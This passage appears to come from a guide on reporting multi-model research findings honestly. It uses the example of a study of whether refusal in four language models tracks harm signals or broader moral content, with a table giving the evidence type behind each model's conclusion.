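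When a model's result is missing, a reader can still work out the lowest and highest possible counts. The count here is one of two models, and adding the missing result for Qwen-14B would make it one of three or two of three. The researchers' prediction for Qwen-14B belongs in the text but shouldn't be counted as a result.

It also helps to state the kind of evidence for each model separately, as Reblitz-Richardson did in the calibration note, where the evidence for each failure comes from one or two of four models. The refusal study, which examined whether a model's decision to refuse draws only on signs of harm or on moral content more broadly, does this in more detail.

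| Model | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Patching between 42 matched pairs of requests | Harm |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Patching at a layer chosen to match OLMo's | Broad moral content |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Patching between 19 matched pairs | More than one harm signal, otherwise unresolved |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Similarity between directions, no intervention | Harm, as a correlation only |

Without the middle column, two of the four models would seem to support the same conclusion equally well, although it was causally tested in only one of them. Reblitz-Richardson calls OLMo the only model tested causally, which is less clear because the conclusions about Llama and Qwen also come from patching. More cautiously, patching supported the harm account in one model, pointed to a different account in another and left a third undecided.
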